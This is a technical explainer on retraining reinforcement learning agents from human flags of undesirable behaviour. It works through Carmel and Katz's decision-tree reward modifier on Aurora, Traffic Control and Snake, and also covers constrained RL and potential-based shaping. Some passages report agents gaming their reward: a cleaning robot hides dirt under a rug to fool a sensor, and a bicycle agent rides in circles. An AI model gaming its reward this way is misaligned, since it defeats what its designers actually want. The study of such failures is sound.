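# Learning from human flags of undesirable behaviour: reward reshaping and retraining of reinforcement learning agents

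## What is learning from flags, and why not write the rule down?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, gets a numerical score for each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect higher scores. An agent can score very well overall and still do particular things that people recognise as wrong. Learning from flags is one way to correct this. People review records of the agent's behaviour and flag the bad parts. A second program, called a classifier, learns from these flags to identify similar behaviour that nobody has reviewed. Engineers then lower the agent's score wherever the classifier detects such behaviour, and train the agent again.

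Aurora is an agent that decides how fast a computer should send data over the internet. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018) presented it in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* as an alternative to the hand-written rules that normally do this job. Many senders share the same links, and none of them knows what the others are doing. Sending too fast makes packets of data pile up in queues or get lost, while sending too slowly wastes capacity. According to *Fair-Aurora* (2026), Aurora uses 93% of a link whose capacity keeps changing, nearly 30 percentage points more than the standard method. But it sometimes slows down when the network is almost idle and packets are arriving promptly. Carmel and Katz (2023), in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, used this slowdown as the running example for their method of retraining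 agents on flagged actions.

### How the controller learns

At the start of each short interval, Aurora receives a state made up of three measurements for each of the last ten intervals. These thirty numbers are its only input. The latency gradient shows whether delays are growing or shrinking. The latency ratio compares the current delay with the lowest delay on that connection so far. The sending ratio is the number of packets sent divided by the number the receiver acknowledged, so a value of 1 means that every packet arrived.

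The agent's action is a single number that raises or lowers the sending rate. For example, an action of −1 divides the rate by 1.025. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action from a state, and in Aurora it is a small neural network. A trajectory is the full record of one run (state, action, next state, next action and so on), and a segment is a contiguous piece of it. The smallest unit is the state-action pair. An engineer would want to flag a pair that combines thirty near-perfect readings with a decision to slow down.

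After each action comes the score, or reward. Jay and colleagues used

$$r = 10 \times \text{throughput} - 1000 \times \text{latency} - 2000 \times \text{loss},$$

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds, and loss as the fraction of packets that went unacknowledged. The agent doesn't chase the next reward alone. Training pushes it towards a high expected discounted return,

$$R = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t,$$

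where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward a hundred steps away still counts for about 37% of its face value. At $\gamma = 0.5$ a reward only ten steps away counts for a tenth of one per cent. This matters in networking because sending too fast first fills up a buffer and only afterwards loses packets. When Jay and colleagues tried three settings, 0.99 learned quickly, 0.5 got to a reasonable policy eventually, and 0 never learned anything useful.

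Retraining means repeating this process with something changed. Here the reward changes, and the agent may start from scratch or continue from what it has already learned.

### Why the reward lets bad behaviour through

The slowdown can survive training because it may barely lower the reward. As a made-up example, suppose Aurora is sending 500 packets a second with a delay of 0.05 seconds and no loss, for a reward of 5,000 − 50 = 4,950. If it slows down by one unit of action, throughput drops to about 488 packets a second and the reward to about 4,828, a fall of only about 2.5%. A policy that occasionally makes this mistake will score almost as well as one that never does, so training has only a weak signal for correcting it.

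Policies that get about the same reward can also generalise differently to situations outside their training. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until each matched the original's average reward. They then searched for situations in which each copy failed to slow down on a bad network. In some copies the failures depended on the gap between the highest and lowest recent sending ratios, and in others on the values themselves.

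The problem is worse when the reward doesn't distinguish wanted from unwanted behaviour. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives a toy example in which a cleaning robot can either carry dirt to a bin or throw a rug over it. The reward counts the squares that a cheap sensor doesn't read as dirty. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that hid the dirt averaged a reward of 24.0 and disposed of none of it, while one that carried dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 and disposed of 3.6 pieces out of 4. This is reward misspecification, a mismatch between the reward the agent trains on and what its designers want. More training on the same reward won't fix it, since hiding dirt already earns the maximum.

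Aurora's slowdown is a milder problem, because the reward there at least favours the right behaviour. Flags could help in either case, by strengthening the signal Aurora already has or by supplying the one the cleaning robot lacks.

### Why not just write the rule?

If engineers know that slowing down on an idle network is wrong, they can forbid it with a formal specification, a machine-checkable statement of which behaviour is allowed. Amir and colleagues describe one for this case. For a chosen small number $\epsilon$, if the latency gradient stays between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the latency ratio stays between 1 and $1+\epsilon$, and the sending ratio is 1, then the agent's output must not be negative. Earlier work with a verification tool had shown that Aurora breaks this rule.

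So an engineer can write the rule down for Aurora, but has to choose $\epsilon$, and the right choice isn't clear. Carmel and Katz used a different threshold, counting conditions as near-perfect if the sending ratio was below 1.2 in all ten intervals. At 1.2, about one packet in six has gone unacknowledged, which another engineer might not call near-perfect. It also isn't clear whether slowing down is still wrong when delays have just started to creep up. An engineer looking at a particular trace may well have a firm answer without having a number to put into a formula.

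*Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with a self-driving car. Defining a full reward for good driving is very hard, but anyone can see that a car driving far too fast is misbehaving.

Formal rules are also harder to handle than people who work with them tend to assume. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 people rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how quantities change over time. The participants had to judge whether every plan that obeyed a rule would win a simple game of capture the flag. They had three possible answers and were right 45% of the time on average. On rules that would have let their team lose, they were wrong more often than right, and they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. The participants only had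 to read rules, whereas an engineer with a complaint about Aurora would have to translate it from English into a formula. Siu and colleagues describe earlier studies of a related logic in which many of the misconceptions showed up during that kind of translation.

All this makes a decent case for flags, but the experiments behind the method don't test it directly. Carmel and Katz produced their Aurora labels with the 1.2 threshold, which is itself a written rule. Gajcin and colleagues simulated their user with criteria such as more than two lane changes in five steps. In both cases the experimenters could define the bad behaviour, so the results don't show whether people can reliably flag something they can't define.

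### Flags and other kinds of feedback

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) classifies feedback by what the person does. In this scheme, a flag is a form of critique, in which someone watches a single piece of behaviour and judges it. The person has to recognise bad behaviour when they see it, but doesn't have to know what the agent should have done instead.

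Demonstrating good behaviour takes much more effort than flagging bad behaviour. To demonstrate congestion control, a person would have to repeatedly look at thirty numbers and pick a good sending rate. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward from such demonstrations, but Kaufmann and colleagues list several problems with them. More than one reward can usually explain the same demonstrations, the agent struggles to outperform its teacher, and people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

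In a comparison, the person looks at two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. Most people find this easier than giving a rating, and they can judge each piece against the other. But the answer is only relative. If Aurora slows down needlessly in both recordings, picking the better one doesn't mark the slowdown as bad. A flag is also only a yes or no, but it applies to one piece of behaviour and means that this piece was unacceptable. Flagging is harder to do consistently, because the person has nothing to compare against and has to keep the same standard in mind from the first recording to the five-hundredth.

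A person who writes a specification has to settle every case in advance, including cases nobody has seen yet, while a person who flags behaviour leaves the unseen cases to the classifier. But a specification is the only one of the four that a machine can check directly against all the states it covers.

### What the classifier gets wrong

A classifier makes a false positive when it labels acceptable behaviour as bad, and a false negative when it misses bad behaviour. Suppose Aurora makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are needless slowdowns. A classifier that catches 90 of them has 10 false negatives. If it also mislabels just 1% of the other 9,900 decisions, it has 99 false positives, and more than half of the penalties are for acceptable decisions.

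A false negative leaves the agent behaving as before, while a false positive pushes it away from something it was doing right. For example, it might learn not to slow down when a queue really is building up, which is what a congestion controller is meant to do. Engineers can usually reduce false positives by requiring stronger evidence before the classifier flags a behaviour, but it then misses more undesirable behaviour.

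### Keeping the penalty apart from the reward

Lowering the reward forces somebody to decide how many packets per second one needless slowdown is worth. Constrained reinforcement learning starts from a different number. It keeps a separate score for undesirable behaviour, the cost function $c$, and sets a limit $d$ on it. Writing $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected discounted reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected discounted cost, the problem is

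$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

For Aurora, $c$ could be 1 for each needless slowdown and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that did it at every step would run up a cost of 100, so a limit of $d = 1$ allows roughly one decision in a hundred. The usual way of solving this, as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, turns it back into a problem with a penalty:

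$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty for each unit of cost. The engineer picks the limit, and the algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ during training, raising it while the agent is over the limit.

Osei's fix for the cleaning robot is a simplified version. The cost was 1 for every piece of dirt covered, plus 1 if the robot ended the run still carrying dirt, and $\lambda$ was fixed at 2. The retrained robot stopped covering dirt and delivered two pieces out of four, while the original had delivered none. The cost function can't be credited with all of the improvement, because the retrained robot also learned from demonstrations of proper cleaning and had 800 training episodes instead of 500. Osei could also write the cost down exactly, whereas learning from flags would mean using the classifier's output as $c$, including its mistakes.

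### From human rewards to learned classifiers

In early work, which Kaufmann and colleagues trace back to 2001, people gave the agent its reward themselves while it was learning. TAMER (2009) treated a trainer's reactions as estimates of how good an action was in the long run, and COACH (2017) treated them as judgements relative to what the agent was currently doing. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Abel, Salvatier and colleagues described a general set-up in which a person sits between the agent and its environment and can change rewards or stop actions. They noted that using a real person slows training down badly, and used programs instead. Training a model to predict the person's judgements avoids this delay. By 2020, Xiao and colleagues were training such a model on yes-or-no feedback about single state-action pairs and adding its output to the ordinary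 reward. In 2022, Cosner and colleagues trained a separate safety model on similar judgements.

### The loop in five steps

The versions of the method differ a good deal in detail, but they share the same loop.

1. **Run the agent** and record trajectories. Engineers have to choose between a finished agent and one still in training, and decide which recordings people will see. Gajcin and colleagues show the highest-scoring ones, where a bad reward is likely to do its damage in plain sight.

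2. **Flag the bad behaviour.** A flag can go on a single state-action pair, a segment or a whole episode. Single steps are easiest to learn from but tedious to mark, and some faults only show over several steps. Flags on longer stretches raise the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which steps were to blame. Somebody also has to decide whether the absence of a flag means that the behaviour was fine or just that nobody noticed it.

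3. **Train the classifier.** The choices are the type of model, the features it works from, and how sure it must be before it fires. Carmel and Katz use decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions, so that engineers can read what the classifier has picked up. Gajcin and colleagues use a neural network.

4. **Reshape the reward.** Engineers can subtract a penalty or scale the reward down, and in both cases they must decide how harshly. They can also feed the classifier's output into a separate cost function, or use it to block the action outright.

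5. **Retrain the agent,** either once, as Carmel and Katz do, or in repeated rounds with fresh flags, as Gajcin and colleagues do until the user is satisfied or the rounds run out. Then someone has to count how much bad behaviour is left. Using the same classifier for the count is cheap, but it will miss whatever the classifier missed during training.

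## How does a set of flags become a retrained agent?

Carmel and Katz go through the loop only once, with labels on single state-action pairs, so their version is a good one to follow in detail. They presented it at FSE, a software engineering conference, in July 2024 under the slightly different title *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Software*.

Katz had already worked on changing Aurora's training with hand-written rules. *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) aimed to stop Aurora from becoming a "bandwidth hog", which keeps raising its sending rate until too little capacity remains for other senders on the link. Engineers had to specify the unwanted behaviour themselves in that project, whereas in the newer method they only label examples of it and a decision tree supplies the rule.

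### Labelled pairs and the grammar

The method starts from a list of triples $(s, a, y)$, where $s$ is a state, $a$ is the action the agent took there, and $y$ is a label, either desirable or undesirable. For Aurora and Snake (a simple video game), Carmel and Katz recorded the state-action pairs while the original agents were still training. An agent in training gets into situations that a trained one mostly avoids. An agent being retrained will probably get into them again, so it helps if the labels cover them.

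Next, an engineer writes a grammar, which is a set of functions that turn the raw state and action into features. If the functions are $g_1, \dots, g_k$, the tree works from

$$\phi(s,a) = (g_1(s,a), \dots, g_k(s,a))$$

instead of the raw numbers. This step matters because an ordinary decision tree compares one feature with one threshold at a time. Suppose the useful question is whether packet loss has gone up since the last interval. With only the raw readings, the tree needs a long staircase of tests to approximate the answer (is the latest reading above 1.1, is the one before it below 1.1, and so on). With a feature for the difference between the two readings, it needs one test.

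Carmel and Katz wrote a different grammar for each of their three case studies. Aurora's has 70 features. One is the action, and the other 69 all come from the last ten sending ratios:

- the ten values themselves
- the differences between neighbouring readings and between readings two apart
- the signs of those differences
- averages over small groups of two or three readings

None of the features uses latency, even though low latency is part of what makes a slowdown needless. Carmel and Katz looked for recordings with very low latency when labelling, which may be why the tree worked without it. But during retraining, Aurora will also run on networks where delays are growing and few packets have been lost so far, and slowing down is often right there. The tree can distinguish this case from an idle network only if the sending ratio has changed too. It often will have, because packets stuck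 in a queue haven't been acknowledged yet, but relying on this is risky.

In Traffic Control, the agent picks one of four light settings at a road junction. Eight lanes lead into the junction, each divided into ten segments, and the state is 80 yes-or-no values for whether each segment has cars in it. The grammar keeps these values and adds differences between neighbouring segments in a lane. It also adds the share of segments with cars in the stretch nearest the junction, for stretches of two to eight segments, which roughly measures the length of the queue. Carmel and Katz left out combinations of segments that were far from the junction or from each other, to keep the tree simple.

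The Snake agent steers a growing snake towards apples without hitting a wall or its own body. It has twelve yes-or-no inputs for the direction of the apple, the direction of any obstacle right next to the snake's head, and the snake's current heading. Averages of these inputs would be meaningless, so the grammar instead allows comparisons between inputs that refer to the same direction, such as whether the heading and the chosen action agree on "up". With these comparisons, the tree can detect a turn in a few tests.

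Carmel and Katz also tried the Snake grammar on the traffic data. The resulting tree had 20 levels, compared with 10 for the proper grammar, and its balanced accuracy was 98%, compared with over 99%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the tree's accuracy on desirable pairs and its accuracy on undesirable pairs. About 85% of the traffic pairs were desirable, so a tree that labelled every pair desirable would have an ordinary accuracy of 85% but a balanced accuracy of only 50%.) Using the wrong grammar seems to reduce readability more than accuracy, at least on this data.

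### Growing and checking the tree

Carmel and Katz train the tree with standard software. The usual algorithm starts with all the labelled pairs in one group, tries the available tests, and keeps the one that best separates the two labels. It then repeats this within each resulting group. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of undesirable pairs in the group. It is 0 when all the labels are the same and 0.5 when the group is evenly split.

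Aurora's set had about 11,000 desirable and 11,000 undesirable pairs, so its impurity starts at 0.5. Suppose the agent sped up in 6,000 of the 22,000 pairs (a made-up number). Speeding up is never the fault in question, so the test "is the action above 0?" puts 6,000 desirable pairs into a group with impurity 0. The other 16,000 pairs include all 11,000 undesirable ones, so $p = 0.69$ and the impurity is 0.43. The average impurity, weighted by group size, drops from 0.5 to 0.31. The algorithm then looks for a test that splits the 16,000, probably one on the sending ratios.

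The finished tree for Aurora was 9 levels deep and matched the labels with over 99.5% accuracy. Snake's was 8 levels deep, with a balanced accuracy of 99.92%. High accuracy was easier to reach because Carmel and Katz had used fixed criteria to produce the labels. They also don't mention testing the trees on held-out pairs.

Before retraining, a person reads the tree. Carmel and Katz suggest comparing the paths that lead to the same label to find what they have in common. If the tree reflects a labelling mistake, or the examples missed an important case, the person can edit it by hand. Carmel and Katz found this manageable for trees up to about five levels deep. The final trees were deeper, and a ten-level tree can have 1,024 end points, so in practice an engineer reads the top levels and has to trust the rest. Carmel and Katz don't report editing any of their three trees, so the experiments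 provide little evidence about whether this step improves the agent.

### The changed training loop

Retraining works like the original training, except that the tree checks every step before the agent learns from it. The whole procedure looks like this, with `alpha` as the reward modifier, a number above 0 and at most 1:

```
# Learn the tree
for each labelled pair (s, a, y):
    add (features(s, a), y) to the examples
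tree = fit_decision_tree(examples)
an engineer inspects the tree and edits it if needed

# Retrain, separately for each value of alpha
start a new agent
repeat until training ends:
    s = current state
    a = the policy's action in s
    r = reward for taking action a in state s
    if tree(features(s, a)) == UNDESIRABLE:
        if r >= 0:
            r = r * alpha
        else:
            r = r / alpha
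    update the policy with s, a, r and the next state
```

With a modifier of 0.1, if the tree fires on a step, a reward of 10 becomes 1 and a reward of −1 becomes −10. The code has to divide negative rewards by the modifier, because multiplying −1 by 0.1 would give −0.1, which is a better reward. If the tree doesn't fire, the reward stays the same.

Both of these steps lose 9 points, although one of them started out ten times further from zero. In general, the agent loses

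$$(1-\alpha)\,r \;\text{ if } r \ge 0, \qquad \left(\tfrac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)|r| \;\text{ if } r < 0.$$

A harsher modifier therefore increases the penalty on negative rewards much more than on positive ones. Going from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the loss on a positive reward only from 90% to 99% of its value, but it raises the loss on a negative reward from 9 times its size to 99 times. A positive reward never drops below zero, however small the modifier, and a reward of exactly 0 gets no penalty.

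Even a mild modifier can matter a lot, though. In the made-up Aurora example from earlier, the agent got 4,950 for keeping its rate and about 4,828 for a needless slowdown, a gap of 122. A modifier of 0.8 reduces the slowdown's reward to about 3,862, which makes the gap nearly nine times as wide. A modifier of 0.1 reduces it to about 483. Carmel and Katz hypothesised that modifiers close to 1 would already reduce the bad behaviour significantly.

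The size of the penalty depends on the reward at that moment. A needless slowdown on a fast link lowers Aurora's reward far more than the same mistake on a slow one, though nobody chose this difference. Carmel and Katz call their choice of formula "quite arbitrary" and note that engineers could use another, such as subtracting an amount. The choice matters because some penalties change which policy is best overall.

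The training loop printed in Carmel and Katz's paper computes the reward for the previous state and action, but appears to run the tree on the current ones. Taken literally, this would put the penalty on the step before the bad one. An action's value in training depends on the rewards that follow from it, so the agent would learn to avoid whatever came just before the bad action instead of the bad action itself. Their written description matches the version above, so the slip is probably in the listing and not in the experiments.

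### Choosing the modifier

The labels don't determine how harsh the modifier should be. Carmel and Katz recommend training several models with different modifier values and keeping the model with the best reward, since a modifier that is too small can disrupt training.

Choosing the model with the highest reward is a strange rule for a method meant to remove bad behaviour. It works if the bad behaviour also hurts the reward, because the highest-reward model is then likely to be one without the behaviour. If the two goals conflict, the rule favours a mild modifier or none at all. For the cleaning robot that hides dirt under a rug, it would favour the model that hides dirt best. An engineer could instead set a limit on bad behaviour and pick the highest-reward model below it, which is close to what constrained reinforcement learning does during training.

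### The three case studies

Carmel and Katz trained 80 models in total, including the ones with a modifier of 1, which leaves the original reward unchanged.

| | Aurora | Traffic Control | Snake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undesirable behaviour | Slowing down on a near-perfect network | Giving empty lanes a green light while other lanes are jammed | Turning off course on the way to an apple, with no obstacle nearby |
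| Undesirable pairs | about 11,000 | about 14,000 | about 3,500 |
| Desirable pairs | about 11,000 | about 82,000 | about 18,000 |
| Modifier values, harshest first | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 |
| Models per value | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Fall in undesirable behaviour | about 60% | about 89.4% | about 93% |
| Reward | kept or improved | improved | about 1.5% lower |
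| Extra training time | up to 38% | about 11% per episode | about 1% |

In all three, agents retrained with lower modifiers showed less undesirable behaviour. Carmel and Katz don't say which modifiers produced the percentages, but given this pattern, it was most likely the lower, harsher ones.

**Aurora** improved the least. Carmel and Katz let each model run for about 500 test steps, until its average reward had settled, and then averaged over the next 1,500. Models with small modifiers generally got higher rewards, so the penalty wasn't making Aurora perform worse, but about 40% of the bad slowdowns remained. Carmel and Katz suggest they remained because the behaviour was so common in the original agent. That can't fully explain it, because a modifier of 0.01 removes nearly all of the reward for a slowdown, which should be enough to train away even a common habit. Another possible reason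 is that Aurora's action is a number on a continuous scale, so a tiny cut in the sending rate counts as a slowdown just as much as a big one, even though it barely affects the network. The agents in the other two studies choose among four separate actions, so they can't show the unwanted behaviour to such a slight degree.

**Traffic Control** has the best combination of results, with much less bad behaviour and a higher reward. Carmel and Katz counted a lane as jammed when the two segments closest to the junction were full. They find the higher reward unsurprising, because giving a green light to an empty road works against the agent's goal. Their starting point may also have helped. They built on Vidali's *Deep Q-Learning Agent for Traffic Signal Control*, a simplified version of the code from a master's thesis, published for people who wanted a place to begin. That agent probably had plenty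 of room for improvement, and a careful engineer might have improved it somewhat without any flags.

**Snake** is the only environment where the reward went down. The original reward was 10 for eating an apple, 1 for moving closer to it, −1 for moving away, and −100 for dying. With a modifier of 0.1, a turn away from the apple gets −10, which cancels the reward for eating one. Carmel and Katz take the 1.5% drop as a sign that very harsh penalties hurt performance slightly, but there might be a more specific cause. If the snake is heading up and the apple is up and to the left, turning left also brings the snake closer. It isn't clear whether turns like this were labelled undesirable. If they were, the tree was penalising some good moves.

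The 1.5% drop may not be real, either. When Carmel and Katz compared the Snake models again, for a different purpose and with a modifier of 0.1, the retrained models scored slightly higher than the originals. Both experiments averaged over four models, so a difference this small that changes direction between them could easily be noise. It is safer to conclude that the penalty made little difference to how well the agent played.

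The reported increases in training time don't cover all the extra work. Aurora's 38% increase is more than the "slight overhead" described in the abstract. Carmel and Katz attribute it to slower training steps, which they hope to speed up with better code. In Traffic Control, the 11% increase covers only the extra time per episode. Models with low modifiers also needed 30 to 40 more iterations to converge than models with high ones, and each model had only 100 training iterations, so this delay probably adds more time than the slower episodes. Trying several modifiers multiplies the total training time, and somebody still has to label the pairs.

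### Who counted the bad behaviour?

To measure success, Carmel and Katz used the ratio

$$\frac{\text{undesirable}}{\text{desirable} + \text{undesirable}}$$

over the behaviour of the retrained agent. They never state how they sorted the new actions into these two groups. They might have used the criterion that produced the original labels, or they might have used the decision tree, which is the same tree that handed out the penalties.

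If the researchers used the criterion, the percentages mean roughly what they seem to. If they used the tree, the percentages measure how much less often the tree fired, and the tree's errors could have made them too high or too low.

Traffic Control illustrates how large the distortion could be. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 decisions and 14.6% of them are bad, as in the labelled pairs. A tree that misses 1% of these 1,460 bad decisions catches 1,445. Suppose retraining then reduces the number it catches by 89.4%, to 153. If the agent still makes the 15 or so bad decisions that the tree misses, the true total is 168, a fall of 88.5%, which is close to the fall measured with the tree. But the agent gets no penalty for bad decisions that the tree misses. If retraining replaced some of the penalised decisions with these, and the 15 grew to 300, the true fall would be only 69%.

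False positives have the opposite effect. If the tree also misclassifies 1% of good decisions as bad, it will report about 100 bad decisions out of 10,000 even for a flawless agent. Many of the 153 could then be false alarms, and the real improvement would be greater than 89.4%. Retraining would also reduce these false alarms somewhat, because the agent is penalised for them too.

So the trees' high accuracy on the labelled pairs is reassuring only if the retrained agent stays in similar situations. Carmel and Katz had a criterion for each study, so with little extra work they could have counted bad behaviour using both the tree and the criterion. Any gap between the two counts would have shown how much bad behaviour the tree missed. A person could also have flagged new recordings of the retrained agents without knowing which model they came from. Carmel and Katz plan a double-blind trial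 in which people classify behaviour.

However the bad decisions were counted, the ratio has another weakness: it divides by all of the agent's behaviour rather than by the number of chances to misbehave. Aurora can slow down needlessly only when the network is near-perfect. If the retrained agent sends data more aggressively, it will fill up queues and encounter fewer near-perfect networks, so its ratio will fall even if it still makes the same mistake at every chance. Similarly, a better traffic agent will face fewer jams, which is welcome but isn't evidence that it handles a jam correctly. Counting bad decisions as a share of near-perfect or jammed states would separate better decisions from fewer chances to make bad ones.

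All three percentages are also relative. A 93% fall leaves 7 of every 100 bad turns the original snake would have made, so whether the behaviour "barely occurs anymore", as Carmel and Katz put it, depends on how often it occurred before.

### Why there is no wider comparison

Safe reinforcement learning is a large field, but Carmel and Katz compared their method with only one earlier technique, VIPER, which copies an agent's policy into a decision tree. They say they left out most of the others because those methods need an exact description of the bad behaviour in advance, while theirs needs only labels. They also point out that their method lets the user trade off some of the bad behaviour against performance instead of aiming to remove it completely, as other methods do. They didn't compare it with other forms of reward reshaping because they see these as components an engineer could use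 within their method, not as competing methods.

The reasons fairly describe what the method is for, but they don't rule out a comparison in these experiments. Carmel and Katz had a criterion for the bad behaviour in each case study, and they could have given it to a method that needs one. They also point out that such methods could use the learned tree as their description. Constrained reinforcement learning already allows a trade-off through its limit on the cost. Some of the earlier work they cite is very close to their own. For example, Zhang and Guo (2022) trained a classifier to predict whether a run was heading for an unsafe state, and lowered the reward according to the predicted risk.

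A direct test of multiplying the reward, as Carmel and Katz do, would compare it on the same agent with subtracting a fixed amount and with treating the tree's output as a cost with a limit. Every version would use the same tree, with the same labels and mistakes, so any difference in the results would come from how the training used them. The experiments show that a penalty based on the tree can reduce bad behaviour, but without such a test they don't show that multiplying the reward is a good way to apply it.

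## What does a penalty do to the best policy?

An optimal policy is one with the highest possible expected return. Training aims for such a policy but usually doesn't reach it. A penalty can therefore help the agent earn more of its original reward if the optimal policy never does what people flagged. But if the optimal policy relies on the flagged behaviour, removing that behaviour lowers the maximum original reward the agent can earn.

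### Flags that agree with the reward, and flags that contradict it

Flags agree with the reward when the optimal policy avoids the flagged behaviour and the agent shows it only because it trained badly. Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's expected return under the original reward, $J'(\pi)$ for its expected return after reshaping, and $\pi^*$ for the optimal policy. A penalty can only take reward away, and it takes nothing from $\pi^*$, which never triggers it. So for any other policy $\pi$,

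$$J'(\pi) \le J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) = J'(\pi^*).$$

However harsh the penalty is, no policy scores higher than $\pi^*$. The penalty widens the gap between $\pi^*$ and policies that misbehave, which gives training a stronger signal. An agent that gets closer to $\pi^*$ also earns more of the original reward. This probably explains why Carmel and Katz found that the retrained agents scored higher than the originals in Traffic Control.

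Flags contradict the reward when every optimal policy includes the flagged behaviour. An agent that stops the behaviour must then earn less than the maximum reward. Osei's cleaning robot is a mild example, because hiding the dirt scored only about 0.1 more than using the bin. With a small penalty for each piece of dirt hidden, using the bin would score higher.

An engineer can't tell from the retrained agent's score whether the flags agree with the original reward. The score can rise even when the flags contradict the reward, if the original agent was far from optimal for unrelated reasons. It can also fall when they agree, if a harsh penalty disrupts training. A better check is to score examples of clean behaviour under the original reward, as Osei did with hand-written policies. If the clean examples score higher than the best flagged ones, the flags probably agree with the reward, at least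 in the situations tested.

The inequality above holds only if the penalty never falls on $\pi^*$. A false positive on any step of $\pi^*$ breaks that condition, and $\pi^*$ may then no longer be the best policy under the penalised reward.

### How big does the penalty have to be?

Suppose a delivery robot has two routes to its goal, and the discount factor is 0.9. On the short route, its first step crosses a flower bed, which people flag. That step has a reward of 0, and the next step reaches the goal and earns 10. On the clean route, the robot gets nothing for four steps and earns 10 on the fifth. The returns are

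$$\text{short: } 0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9, \qquad \text{clean: } 0.9^4 \times 10 = 6.561.$$

The flags conflict with the reward here, because the flagged short route returns 2.439 more than the clean route. An additive penalty $p$ on the first step lowers the short route's return to $9 - p$, so the clean route becomes better only when $p$ exceeds 2.439. The optimal policy still crosses the flower bed every time when $p$ is 2.4, but never when $p$ is 2.5. Real agents usually change more gradually, because they face many choices with different gaps and don't learn any of them perfectly.

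Carmel and Katz's multiplicative penalty has no effect on this robot, because the flagged step has a reward of 0. Many tasks give a reward only at the end, so this could easily happen outside a made-up example. It couldn't happen in Snake, where no step has a reward of 0.

An engineer might try to fix this by adding a constant to every reward. Suppose the robot waits at the goal forever after arriving, with a reward of 0 per step. Adding a constant $b$ to every step then raises the return of both routes by $b/(1-0.9) = 10b$, so without a penalty the short route stays ahead by 2.439. But the constant changes what a modifier of 0.1 does:

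| Added to every reward | Flagged step's reward, before and after the modifier | Short route | Clean route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 → 0 | 9 | 6.561 | short |
| +1 | 1 → 0.1 | 18.1 | 16.561 | short |
| +3 | 3 → 0.3 | 36.3 | 36.561 | clean |
| −1 | −1 → −10 | −10 | −3.439 | clean |

The task is the same in all four rows, but whether the modifier works depends on where the engineer put the zero point. Engineers wouldn't normally consider flower beds when making that choice.

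*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policies are optimal. The modifier's deduction grows by the same factor, so it keeps its effect. An additive penalty stays the same, so if the goal is worth 1,000 instead of 10, the penalty has to be raised above 243.9.

The modifier's effect depends on how large the flagged step's own reward is compared with the rest of the task. But a bad step is often attractive because of the rewards it leads to. The robot crosses the flower bed to reach the reward of 10 on the other side, which the modifier does not change.

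### Why potential-based shaping can't remove the behaviour

Changing a reward can have odd side effects. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on reward shaping, cites an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it could collect the reward again on every lap.

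Ng, Harada and Russell worked out in 1999 which additions avoid this problem. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they gave each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. When the agent moves from $s$ to the next state $s'$, the reward changes by

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

They proved that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged in any environment. To see why, add up the discounted changes along a trajectory:

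$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) + \dots$$

The $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the first step cancels against the $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the second, and the same happens at every later step. After $T$ steps only the two ends are left:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

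If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. The remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends only on the starting state, which no policy can influence. Every policy's return from that state therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step takes back the potential that the previous step added. No step follows the last one to take back its potential, so in runs that end, final states must also have a potential of zero.

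Suppose an engineer tries to keep the robot out of the flower bed by giving that state a potential of −5 and every other state a potential of 0. The reward for stepping in is now $0 + 0.9 \times (-5) - 0 = -4.5$, but the reward for stepping out to the goal is $10 + 0.9 \times 0 - (-5) = 15$. The return is $-4.5 + 0.9 \times 15 = 9$, exactly as before, so the short route is still best. A more negative potential would increase the penalty for stepping in, but the larger reward for stepping out would still cancel it.

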